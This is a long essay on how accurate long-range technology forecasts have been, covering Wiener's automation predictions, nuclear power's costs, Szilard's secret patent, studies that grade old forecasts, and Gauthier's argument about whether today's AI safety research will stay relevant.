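Wiener predicted "the factory without employees" and a critical situation within ten to twenty years. If a war drew workers into the forces, he thought there might be large-scale unemployment within two years. He had already refused to advise a company that wanted to build controls for such factories, but he expected somebody else to do it. He suggested that the union might make the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the idea, and offered to support either course.

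In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour. He argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the conditions of slaves, in routine office work as much as on the factory floor. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that people had dismissed Wiener as an alarmist. War broke out in Korea ten months after his letter, and American unemployment fell to about 3%. The Korean War was only a partial test of his forecast, since he had a world war in mind. But unemployment was still only 3.5% in 1969, at the end of the twenty years his forecast covered. Wiener never gave up the idea. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, the year he died, he wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer a matter of conjecture.

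Jonah Sinick says in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* that Wiener relied on a single argument that felt strong and paid too little attention to economics. Sinick borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so that 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units can make fifteen of each. Some workers have to move from hot dogs to buns, but nobody has to be unemployed.

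The example works only if customers want five more hot dogs and can pay for them. In 1964 a group of prominent Americans argued that customers could not pay.

### The Triple Revolution and the commission

On 22 March 1964 the chemist Linus Pauling and 34 others sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Two of the three revolutions were nuclear weapons and the demand for human rights, but the memorandum was mainly about the third, "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It forecast that cybernation would bring almost unlimited production with less and less human labour.

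The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that most people can buy goods only because they have jobs, so if machines took the jobs, factories would sit idle for lack of buyers while people were out of work. As evidence, it noted that output per hour grew by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963 while unemployment stayed at or above 5.5%. It thought over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it attributed only about 200,000 to private industry's own efforts. It expected no significant job creation in the private sector in coming years if computers spread through services as well. It therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

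Private employers added nearly 10 million jobs in the next five years.

Congress created a commission on the subject in August 1964, and Reuther was one of its members. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the "extreme view" that a glut of productivity would make paid employment obsolete. It explained unemployment with a piece of accounting. Unemployment falls only when

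growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − decline in hours worked

Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by 2.4% a year, too slowly to keep unemployment from rising. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have been enough. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The committee had mistaken a long shortage of spending for a permanent change in production. Tax cuts in 1964 did much to end the shortage, though the growing war in Vietnam was also about to create jobs and take young men out of the labour market.

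The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but it acknowledged that displaced workers could suffer. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46% in seven years, and machines had pushed many Black farm workers into cities just as factory jobs there became scarce. The commission recommended public jobs for people who could find no other work and a minimum income for families, which was fairly close to what the Ad Hoc Committee wanted. Reuther and four other members agreed with the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

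Its figures also bear on Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week. Average hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year. At that rate, a 45-hour week would shrink to about 32 hours in a century. Reaching fifteen hours would have required a fall of 1.1% a year, about three times as fast.

### Early or wrong?

Since 1950, American unemployment has never come close to the 25% or so of 1933, even when pandemic lockdowns briefly pushed it to nearly 15% in April 2020. Wiener's defenders say that he misjudged only the date. In *AI panics*, the linguist Mark Liberman writes that Wiener badly underestimated how hard it would be to make machines recognise patterns, control complex movements and understand speech. If so, machines lacked the abilities on which his forecast depended, and the decades after 1950 are weak evidence of what will happen when they have them.

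This defence works better for offices than for the car factory, Wiener's own example. One of Liberman's readers points out that General Motors installed its first assembly-line robot in 1961 and that by 1979 Fiat was advertising a car "built by robots". Car factories therefore got the machines roughly when Wiener predicted. The machines eliminated many factory jobs over the following decades, but the general unemployment he expected did not follow.

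Readers of Sinick's post also objected to his use of the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of American men in the labour force fell from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. Sinick answered that more men were now students or pensioners, and that more wives had jobs. Among men aged 25 to 54, a group that excludes most students and pensioners, the share still fell from about 97% in the mid-1950s to about 89%. Some of the men outside the labour force probably did lose jobs to machines. But so many women took jobs that a larger share of all people aged 25 to 54 works now than in Wiener's day.

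The best argument that forecasts of mass unemployment were early rather than wrong is that workers who lose one job can move to another only while people can still do something better or more cheaply than machines. As one reader put it, if a machine could do any job that a person of average intelligence can do, for less than that person needs to live on, moving to another job would not help. Technology's effect on work can also change sharply. Railways gave city horses more work for decades, until trucks took it over. A long record of machines creating work is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a machine could do the new work too. The comparison with horses is limited, because people can have savings and vote.

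People have also declared Wiener right too early. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) said the trend was moving toward what he had predicted, but American unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% by late 2019.

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, with 6.9 million people out of work, compared with 4.5% and 7.8 million a year earlier (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 between January and October, after cutting jobs in 2025, partly because spending on AI led companies to build so many data centres.

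Other figures from the same month look worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Los Angeles Times reports that 178,000 people left the workforce. Retirements and tighter immigration rules have reduced the number of people looking for work, so unemployment can now stay low with hardly any new jobs. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expected job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because of higher interest rates and partly because companies would use AI for work that people had done. An unemployment rate of 4% rules out a crisis of the kind Wiener described, at least for now, but a few occupations could easily have lost many jobs without changing the rate much. None of these totals separates the effects of AI, interest rates and immigration.

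### Electricity too cheap to meter

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in September 1954 that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected them to live much longer, to travel fast and safely, and to know of regional famines only as history.

Defenders of the nuclear industry later said that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atoms, and not fission, which splits heavy ones and powers all of today's reactors. The government was then running a secret fusion programme, so he couldn't have mentioned it publicly. The historian Thomas Wellock checked this claim for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its *Too Cheap to Meter* reports that he found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it, and that the speech dealt with fission throughout. A few days after the speech, when radio interviewers asked about commercial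 power from atomic piles (fission reactors), Strauss said that such cheap electricity might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very distant prospect.

Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself. Power companies objected at once. The president of a Cleveland utility called the idea a myth, because fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. Strauss compared the cheap electricity he predicted to water, which many households then bought for a flat fee. A flat fee would be reasonable for nuclear power, since a reactor costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is running, but the fee could still be high.

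In practice the power stations were expensive. The US Department of Energy found in 1986 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times the original estimates. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. They cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion and can generate about 2.2 million kilowatts, so each kilowatt of capacity cost nearly $16,000. If investors require a 7% annual return and the reactors run 90% of the time, that return alone adds about 14 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, while the uranium fuel adds less than one cent.

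People dispute whether changing safety rules, poor management or a lack of standard designs did most to raise the cost of American reactors. South Korea built reactors far more cheaply, so such high costs are not inevitable. Nuclear power supplies about two-thirds of France's electricity but only about 9% of the world's, down from a peak of about 17% in the 1990s.

### The atomic forecasts that came true

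Forecasts of nuclear weapons were much more accurate. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, eighteen years before the discovery of the neutron. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* notes that his bombs were quite different from real ones. They were small, but they burned indefinitely and left battlefields uninhabitable. Wells got the weapon roughly right, but he also made the same mistakes as Strauss and Wiener. He imagined that in the 1950s atomic engines would provide power so cheap that huge numbers of miners and other workers would lose their jobs.

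The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. The next year, in London, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron breaks up an atom and releases two more neutrons, which break up two more atoms, and so on. After *n* rounds there are 2^*n* neutrons. Eighty rounds are enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take less than a millionth of a second. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and amendments that summer covered the critical mass and the possibility of an explosion. The British War Office refused his request to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty agreed to it in February 1936, after he had written about bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

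Sinick was not impressed that Szilard hid the patent. MIRI quotes him as saying it was obvious that anything releasing a huge amount of concentrated energy can destroy things, and that a Jewish refugee from the Nazis wouldn't want them to have it. Sinick would have given Szilard more credit if he had hidden the patent years before the Nazis came to power. He would also have given more credit to early quantum physicists if they had kept their work secret because they vaguely sensed a danger.

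He is right that the step from a chain reaction to a bomb was obvious, but the chain reaction was not. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine", and most other scientists took no interest for at least five years. Szilard didn't know which element would work, and his experiments failed. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it need not maintain the patent, but he withdrew the letter weeks later when he learned that German chemists had split uranium. AI Impacts lists the secret patent among past efforts that resemble today's work on AI risk, and calls it a reasonably good example.

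Szilard's later efforts at secrecy had mixed results. In 1939 he asked physicists outside Germany not to publish work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot in Paris published anyway, and German scientists alerted their government that April. But by May 1940, Szilard and his colleagues had persuaded many American scientists and journal editors to withhold such work.

In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, advised the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report argued that no country could keep the basic science secret, and that a nuclear arms race would be "on in earnest not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, expected the Soviet Union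 to need up to twenty, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the report. The report also said rivals might catch up in eight to ten years, but the Soviet Union didn't have as many nuclear weapons as the United States until the late 1970s.

### Why the bomb was easier to foresee than the bill

Wiener gave much of the reason in 1950, when he said that "atomic bombs do not compete with power companies". A government at war will pay almost anything for a weapon that works, whether or not its energy is cheaper than coal. Physicists could therefore largely predict the bomb from the energy in an atom, but the price of electricity also depended on steel, wages, interest rates, safety rules and the cost of every other fuel over decades. Wiener himself got this wrong. He thought the world needed atomic power because oil and coal would run out within centuries, "if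 not decades".

Predicting the arms race also required little economics. The Chicago scientists had to assume only that foreign physicists could do what they had done, and that foreign governments would be as frightened as their own. Keynes and Wiener had a harder task. Keynes was right about growth, and Wiener was partly right about the machines, but both misjudged how millions of people would respond, for example by taking new jobs or by spending a pay rise instead of working less.

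The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that, unless countries restricted nuclear weapons, some would certainly go off within ten years. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1975. Nine countries have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Such dangers are hard to forecast because they depend on people's choices and not mainly on physics, which determines whether a weapon is possible. Kennedy gave his warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and it may have helped prevent the spread he feared.

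## How accurate long-range forecasts have been, and why they miss

The stories of the atomic bomb and the electricity bill suggest that people forecast machines better than their effects on society, but people remember those stories because of how they ended. Researchers have gathered better evidence by collecting large numbers of old forecasts and grading all of them, including the dull ones. Only a handful of such studies exist, and most tested whether a technology arrived. Few tested whether anyone foresaw the problems that came with it, which matters more to someone deciding what to work on.

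### Whether the technology arrived

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half had arrived by then.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts gave each forecast a mark from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes got some of the best marks, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst. The pass mark was strict. If seven experts gave a forecast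 a 2, meaning that it was good and had come true, and the eighth gave it a 5, it averaged about 2.4 and failed.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communications were right, while no other field did better than about half. Albright attributes the difference to a trend they could extend, since computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so. There was no such trend for hibernation, which they also forecast.

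Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser wondered whether they could have meant this, since so many of the items were radical. He found the answer in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given the innovations on the first list probabilities above 83%, nearly twice the share that came true.

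Albright's study has no baseline, which is its main weakness. Nobody in 1967 asked other well-informed people about the same 100 innovations, so there is no way to tell how many of the successful forecasts were easy. Large companies were already running their payrolls on computers, for example, so it took little insight to expect more of this.

Military forecasts seem to have been much more accurate. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 1, giving an average of 0.76. Forecasts about information technology were again more accurate, scoring 0.87 for sensors, cyber warfare and command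 systems, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

The scientists gave a forecast the full score of 1 if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system, put it on sale, or used it even experimentally. The forecast that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy ground targets could score 1 without any claim about who would own the drones or how they would affect an army that relied on tanks. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out forecasts about how wars would be fought, although they thought many of these were "exceptionally prescient".

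They also turned some conditional projections into forecasts by changing statements that a technology might be available if research went well into statements that it would be. Their list also contains opposites. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles, so one of the two was almost certain to be right. The scoring also did not penalize forecasters for failing to mention a technology that turned out to matter. Kott and Perconti consider this last weakness the most serious, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not foresee.

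Kott and Perconti contrast their score of 0.76 with the work of Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead were right. The marking rules could explain much of this gap. Suppose someone in 1990 forecast a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right because the device existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the device came 15 years early. They allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and its target date, which here is nine years either way.

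In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that half would happen and half would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, compared with about nine expected by chance.

### What the technology did to people

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the harder question of effects. His *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) compares predictions made between the telephone's invention in 1876 and about 1940 with what happened. The best forecasters understood both the engineering and the business. In 1878, when telephones mostly connected two fixed places, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network that would join homes, shops and factories through a central office. A year later, William Preece of the British Post Office told a parliamentary committee that Britain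 needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys.

The telephone had some opposing effects. It helped companies work in skyscrapers, where messengers would otherwise have filled the lifts, and it helped people move to the suburbs. Anyone who had predicted either crowding or sprawl could claim to have been right. Pool also studied a single invention that succeeded, which makes grand predictions about it look wise. He did not compare them with equally grand predictions about inventions that failed.

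A larger sample of forecasts comes from the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky published an assessment of them in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in 2022, when he was co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had a stake in the outcome, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history and sceptics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts, and he asked the company Arb Research to score the forecasts.

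Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction, ignored their novels, and sorted the predictions by whether they concerned only what technology could do or also how it would interact with the economy or culture. For predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Karnofsky reports the totals and the figures for technology alone. The second column below is the totals minus the technology-only figures. Both columns leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous.

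| | Right about technology alone | Right about technology and the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. Together they were right in 51% of their predictions about technology and 35% of the others. This is the best numerical evidence that a technology's effects are harder to foresee than the technology itself, but it is far from conclusive. Predictions about culture tend to be vaguer and harder to score, and the figures do not separate new problems from other social changes.

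Asimov did best. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their telephones, though he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would conquer the common cold and in another that they would still be looking for a cure, so one of the two predictions was almost certain to be right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave each undated one the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Many of the scores therefore depend on deadlines the writers never set.

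The essay *Futurism's Track Record* similarly argues, from a wider reading of history, that futurists have been fairly accurate about what would become feasible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting long-term social consequences. This is an impression rather than a count, but it agrees with the figures for the three writers.

### How much the marking matters

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts show how much a score can depend on who gives it. Volunteers marked the long list of predictions he made in 1999. They judged about as many of those for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. They judged 52% of those for 2019 flatly false, and in that group false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered hits by almost three to one. Karnofsky rates this record between "mediocre" and "fine".

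An admirer credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list on Wikipedia. A much stricter grader marked the same list by what Kurzweil wrote and gave him 7%. None of the other well-known futurists this grader could score properly did better than 10%. The grader objected to counting "weakly true" predictions as true, and thought that people with deep knowledge of one industry, such as Microsoft's managers in the 1990s, had done far better. But the grader picked those successful forecasters from memory, so that comparison is biased.

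A forecaster can also get a perfect score by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets by the early 2020s, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. In one, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but gives little idea of what the future will be like.

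In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) came to think that little of value can be learned from the track records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He had looked for studies that graded such forecasts and had commissioned one himself. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and whether they were right depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Even exact forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the graders found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

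Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. A forecaster who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but poorly if they were 90% sure. Most had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their predictions. The studies were not controlled experiments, so if one group did better than another, nobody could tell whether its method was the cause. Muehlhauser also doubted that these results would apply to the forecasts he and his colleagues made when they awarded grants.

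These objections seriously weaken comparisons between studies, such as Albright's 45% and Kott and Perconti's 76%. They weaken comparisons within one study less, because the same people judged every forecast by the same rules. Two of those comparisons have given the same result more than once. Forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other fields in both Albright's study and Kott and Perconti's, and all three science fiction writers predicted technology more accurately than its effects. The computing forecasts may simply have been easier to get right.

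The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these faults by asking experts precise questions and requiring probabilities. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance by less than people often suggest when they cite Tetlock's 2005 book as showing that expert political forecasts are no better than chance after five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

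In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute graded early results from its 2022 forecasting tournament. Experts on AI had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, had expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. The forecasts were only three years old, so they are weak evidence about accuracy over thirty years. But both groups underestimated the speed of progress, even though Albright had found computing the easiest field to predict. They were also again forecasting what a machine could do, not the trouble it might cause.

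### The search for people who acted early

Two AI safety organisations looked for people who had prepared for a problem decades in advance and been right to do so. In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to examine past attempts to plan that far ahead, and promised beforehand to publish their entire email exchange. He considered Arrhenius, Wiener and *The Limits to Growth*. He also considered a 1975 study of the risk of nuclear reactor accidents, but thought it too specialised and made up of too many small predictions. He couldn't connect long-term Cold War plans with how the war ended.

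Sinick found no source to confirm the most impressive success he came across, and it may not have happened. The economist Lant Pritchett had said that the Ford Foundation set up a think tank in India ten years before the economic crisis of 1991, and that people influenced by it later made the reforms that ended the crisis. On this account, a modest grant helped produce trillions of dollars of growth. MIRI published its findings after only a few cases and drew no confident conclusions.

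In 2020, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts scored 20 cases in which people acted on an expected threat. He spent about half an hour on each case and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The final score was a weighted average, with weights totaling 44. The number of years between the action and the expected threat had a weight of 20, a lack of feedback along the way had 10, the complexity of the prediction had 5, and the novelty of the threat had 3. The severity of the threat, the level of concern among other scientists, and how specific the solution was had 2 each.

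Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance scored highest of the new cases at 7.11, just below the 7.24 that Korzekwa gave Szilard for comparison. But Korzekwa scored Fleming as if he had spoken more than twenty years before the first documented resistance to penicillin, and the resistance actually came first. Under the scheme, twenty years of warning is rated 9.6 and no warning is rated 2.75. Correcting the date would therefore lower the total by (9.6 − 2.75) × 20/44, or about 3.1 points, to about 4.0, slightly below the score for preparations for Hurricane Katrina. Measuring the warning time from the speech to the later spread of resistance in hospitals would add back only a little, because that spread came just a few years after the speech.

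The scores also don't measure whether predictions were correct. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* scored 5.99, higher than the year 2000 repairs at 5.76, because early action against a new and severe threat scores well even if the threat never arrives. Korzekwa doubted that much could be learned from Ehrlich's case, since the prediction was so far from reality. The survey found no clear example of prescient action but identified six cases that deserved a closer look.

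Both searches were about problems, unlike most of the graded studies. But they rely on one person's judgement of a few cases, and they started from cases that somebody already thought promising, so they can't show how often early preparation succeeds.

### Recurring errors

Some forecasters let demand grow while keeping technology fixed. Jevons did this when he dismissed petroleum, though that explains only a small part of his error. Forecasters who think hard about one technology can still neglect others. Crookes expected chemists to transform farming, but his forecast failed because he kept almost everything else fixed, including the seeds and ploughs that determined how much land could grow wheat.

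In a 1978 book, the political scientist William Ascher compared decades of American forecasts about population, the economy, energy and transport. He found that up-to-date core assumptions contributed more to accuracy than sophisticated methods did. He called the failure to update them "assumption drag". Forecasters can easily make this mistake when they borrow figures from another field, as energy experts usually do with population projections.

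Population forecasts have missed changes that were already under way. In the late 1940s, after the baby boom had begun, American demographers still assumed birth rates about as low as those of the 1930s. They then made the opposite mistake. In 1967, when birth rates had been falling for ten years, the Census Bureau projected a population of roughly 280 to 360 million for 2000. The census counted 281 million, near the bottom of that range. Ehrlich's forecast of famine, published during a record Indian harvest, fits this pattern only in part, because he knew about the new wheat but gave it little weight.

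People also misjudge a device when they see only its first, crude version or a small number of copies. Rosenberg, an economic historian, describes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* a US National Academy of Sciences committee that considered gas turbines for aircraft in 1940. The committee called turbines impractical because it expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when piston engines weighed little more than one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Most experts before 1950 thought a few computers would meet the whole world's needs. Rosenberg finds this reasonable if they had in mind a machine like ENIAC, which was more than 100 feet long and used 18,000 vacuum tubes.

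The value of a device can also depend on an invention that isn't ready yet. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. It became valuable to telephone companies once they could send its light through glass fibre. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

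Judging by a few copies can make people too hopeful as well, as it did the early enthusiasts for the car.

Forecasters can also forget that a warning may lead people to prevent what it predicts. The warning about CFCs is the clearest case. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that, without controls on these chemicals, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. But a forecaster can't claim credit just because a disaster didn't happen. The world avoided the wheat shortage Crookes had calculated mainly because farmers planted new land, not because he had warned of it.

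A forecast can fail even if nobody hears it, because the forecaster may follow one measure closely and forget that people will react to the thing being measured. One forecaster of the covid pandemic expected much larger differences between countries with and without lockdowns than there turned out to be. He or she tracked infections carefully, but the forecast implied that people would go on eating in restaurants as usual while hospitals overflowed and everyone knew somebody who was ill. Many people stayed at home without being ordered to. The futurist Patrick Dixon made a similar mistake in 1998, when he predicted that homes would have many telephone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. He was roughly right about the price, but mobile phones made the extra lines pointless.

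The covid forecaster noticed the same error in how people thought about AI. Many who followed the technical progress closely didn't foresee how much public alarm a system like ChatGPT would cause, or that companies would connect their early systems to the internet while researchers were still discussing how to keep a dangerous one confined. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy predicted part of this in 2015, when they wrote that commercial and military competition would push people to release such systems. A forecaster can catch some of these mistakes by describing an ordinary day in the predicted world and asking whether people would really behave that way.

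### Selection of cases

These errors are all easy to illustrate, partly because people retell forecasts that failed in interesting ways. Rosenberg says he deliberately chose many of his examples from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, so his readers learn about the people who doubted the computer but not those who were right to doubt the flying car. He also says the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail, so someone who dismissed every new device would usually have been right.

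Forecasting can look much less accurate than it is when writers retell spectacular failures more often than other forecasts. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasts fail spectacularly and the other 80 are uneventful. If writers retell half of the failures but only one in forty of the rest, readers will hear of ten failures and two other forecasts. They will conclude that about 83% of forecasts fail badly, when the true figure is 20%. More anecdotes won't correct this estimate if writers choose them in the same way.

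Selective examples can also make forecasters look better than they were. Muehlhauser notes that believers in long-range forecasting cite a few people who were right, while skeptics cite a few embarrassing failures. Both groups could cite Bell, since Pool admired his 1878 description of a telephone network, but Rosenberg calls him short-sighted for titling his 1876 patent "Improvements in Telegraphy".

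Stories about overturned problems are open to the same distortion. City horses, coal and the wheat shortage are famous because they ended in surprise. A historian could equally well choose cancer, which President Nixon made a national priority in 1971, but it still kills about 600,000 Americans a year and so doesn't suggest that today's worries will look quaint. Historians can avoid this distortion by choosing a list of problems before looking at what happened to them. Gallup's first reading, from 1935, provides such a list, and technology has overturned none of its top four problems. Four problems from one country are a very small sample, but nobody chose them for how they turned out.

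## Whether AI safety research done now will still matter

In 2018 Jon Gauthier, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had just attended a workshop on what AI safety researchers should work on. Many researchers in the field believed that making the next generation of AI systems safe would also help with far more powerful systems later. Gauthier used the example of the city horse to question this assumption. He suspected that some of this work would become obsolete, as the manure cart did when cars replaced horses.

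### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier divided safety research by how far ahead it looks. Some researchers fix faults such as bias in systems already in use. Others study theoretical questions about machines more intelligent than people. His argument concerned the research in between, on systems more powerful and more widely used than those of 2018. This research includes reward specification (defining rewards that lead an AI system to behave as intended), preventing side effects, and keeping systems under human control.

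Gauthier's first premise was that safety problems depend on the technological paradigm, by which he meant the tools and procedures engineers use in a given period, not the larger framework of scientific theory and standards that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. For example, a city has to get rid of manure if it moves its goods by horse, but not if it uses trucks. His second premise was that paradigms change, usually in ways that people working inside them fail to imagine. He used city horses as evidence that such a change can make both problems and their solutions irrelevant. He concluded that the value of today's safety work for the distant future depends on whether today's paradigm will still be in use when AI becomes really dangerous.

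Gauthier found the chance of a paradigm change hard to estimate and gave no figure. But a simple formula shows what his conclusion depends on:

*V* = *V*₀ × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*]

Here *V*₀ is what the work would be worth if the paradigm lasted, *p* is the chance that it lasts until dangerous systems arrive, and *k* is the share of the work that carries over if it doesn't. Suppose a paradigm has a 50% chance of lasting any given twenty years, and 30% of the work carries over. The work then keeps about 89% of its value if dangerous systems arrive in five years, but only 55% if they arrive in thirty. Someone who expects powerful AI soon can therefore accept all of Gauthier's premises and continue working much as before.

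Gauthier saw two ways that current AI safety research might not matter later. Researchers may be working on the wrong problems, as a sanitary engineer in 1895 would have been if he hoped to help the cities of 1950. Gauthier thought reward specification might be one such problem. Or researchers may be working on the right problem but developing solutions that won't carry over. Cars run people over, as horses did, but he pointed out that the airbags and stop lights that save lives today look nothing like the old protections against runaway horses. The two possibilities need separate tests, because a problem can persist after all the early solutions to it have become obsolete.

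### What the horse era could have known

British lawmakers of the horse era had thought of both exhaust and drunk drivers, which Gauthier named as dangers of the car that technologists of the time could not have foreseen. An act of 1872 made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage, a horse or a steam engine on a public road. In 1897 a London court fined George Smith, who had driven his electric cab into a building while drunk. The 1896 rule against visible smoke addressed exhaust, but not invisible gases or the number of cars.

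The stop light also did not have to wait for the car. In December 1868, London put up a gas-lit signal, designed by a railway engineer, to control horse traffic outside Parliament. It exploded within weeks and injured a policeman, and the city dropped the idea for decades. New York's first traffic code, from 1903, when most vehicles were still horse-drawn, required drivers to keep slow vehicles near the kerb and to signal before turning.

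Solutions that dealt with traffic therefore carried over, while those that dealt with the animal, such as manure carts and trucks for carcasses, did not. Gauthier's analogy shows that a solution can depend on the paradigm, but some depend on it more than others, and researchers can often examine this in advance.

He also gave the planners of the 1890s only two options, to reduce the number of horses or to remove the waste. Reformers were already suggesting a third, to replace horses with electric or motor vehicles. Two decades of cleaner streets were worth paying for even though the horses eventually went, and New York still had more than 100,000 of them in 1917. Safety research that improves today's AI systems has a similar value, which *V* leaves out.

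### What other researchers replied

Gauthier published some of the replies from his colleagues. Several thought safety research would carry over from one paradigm to another. He agreed about the most philosophical parts but was not convinced about the more technical work. Others suggested that safety research might itself cause the next paradigm change. For example, building a vision system that graffiti on a stop sign could not fool might require inventing a new kind of machine learning. Gauthier thought this was possible, but said people could just as well describe such research as doing machine learning better, and that calling it safety added nothing.

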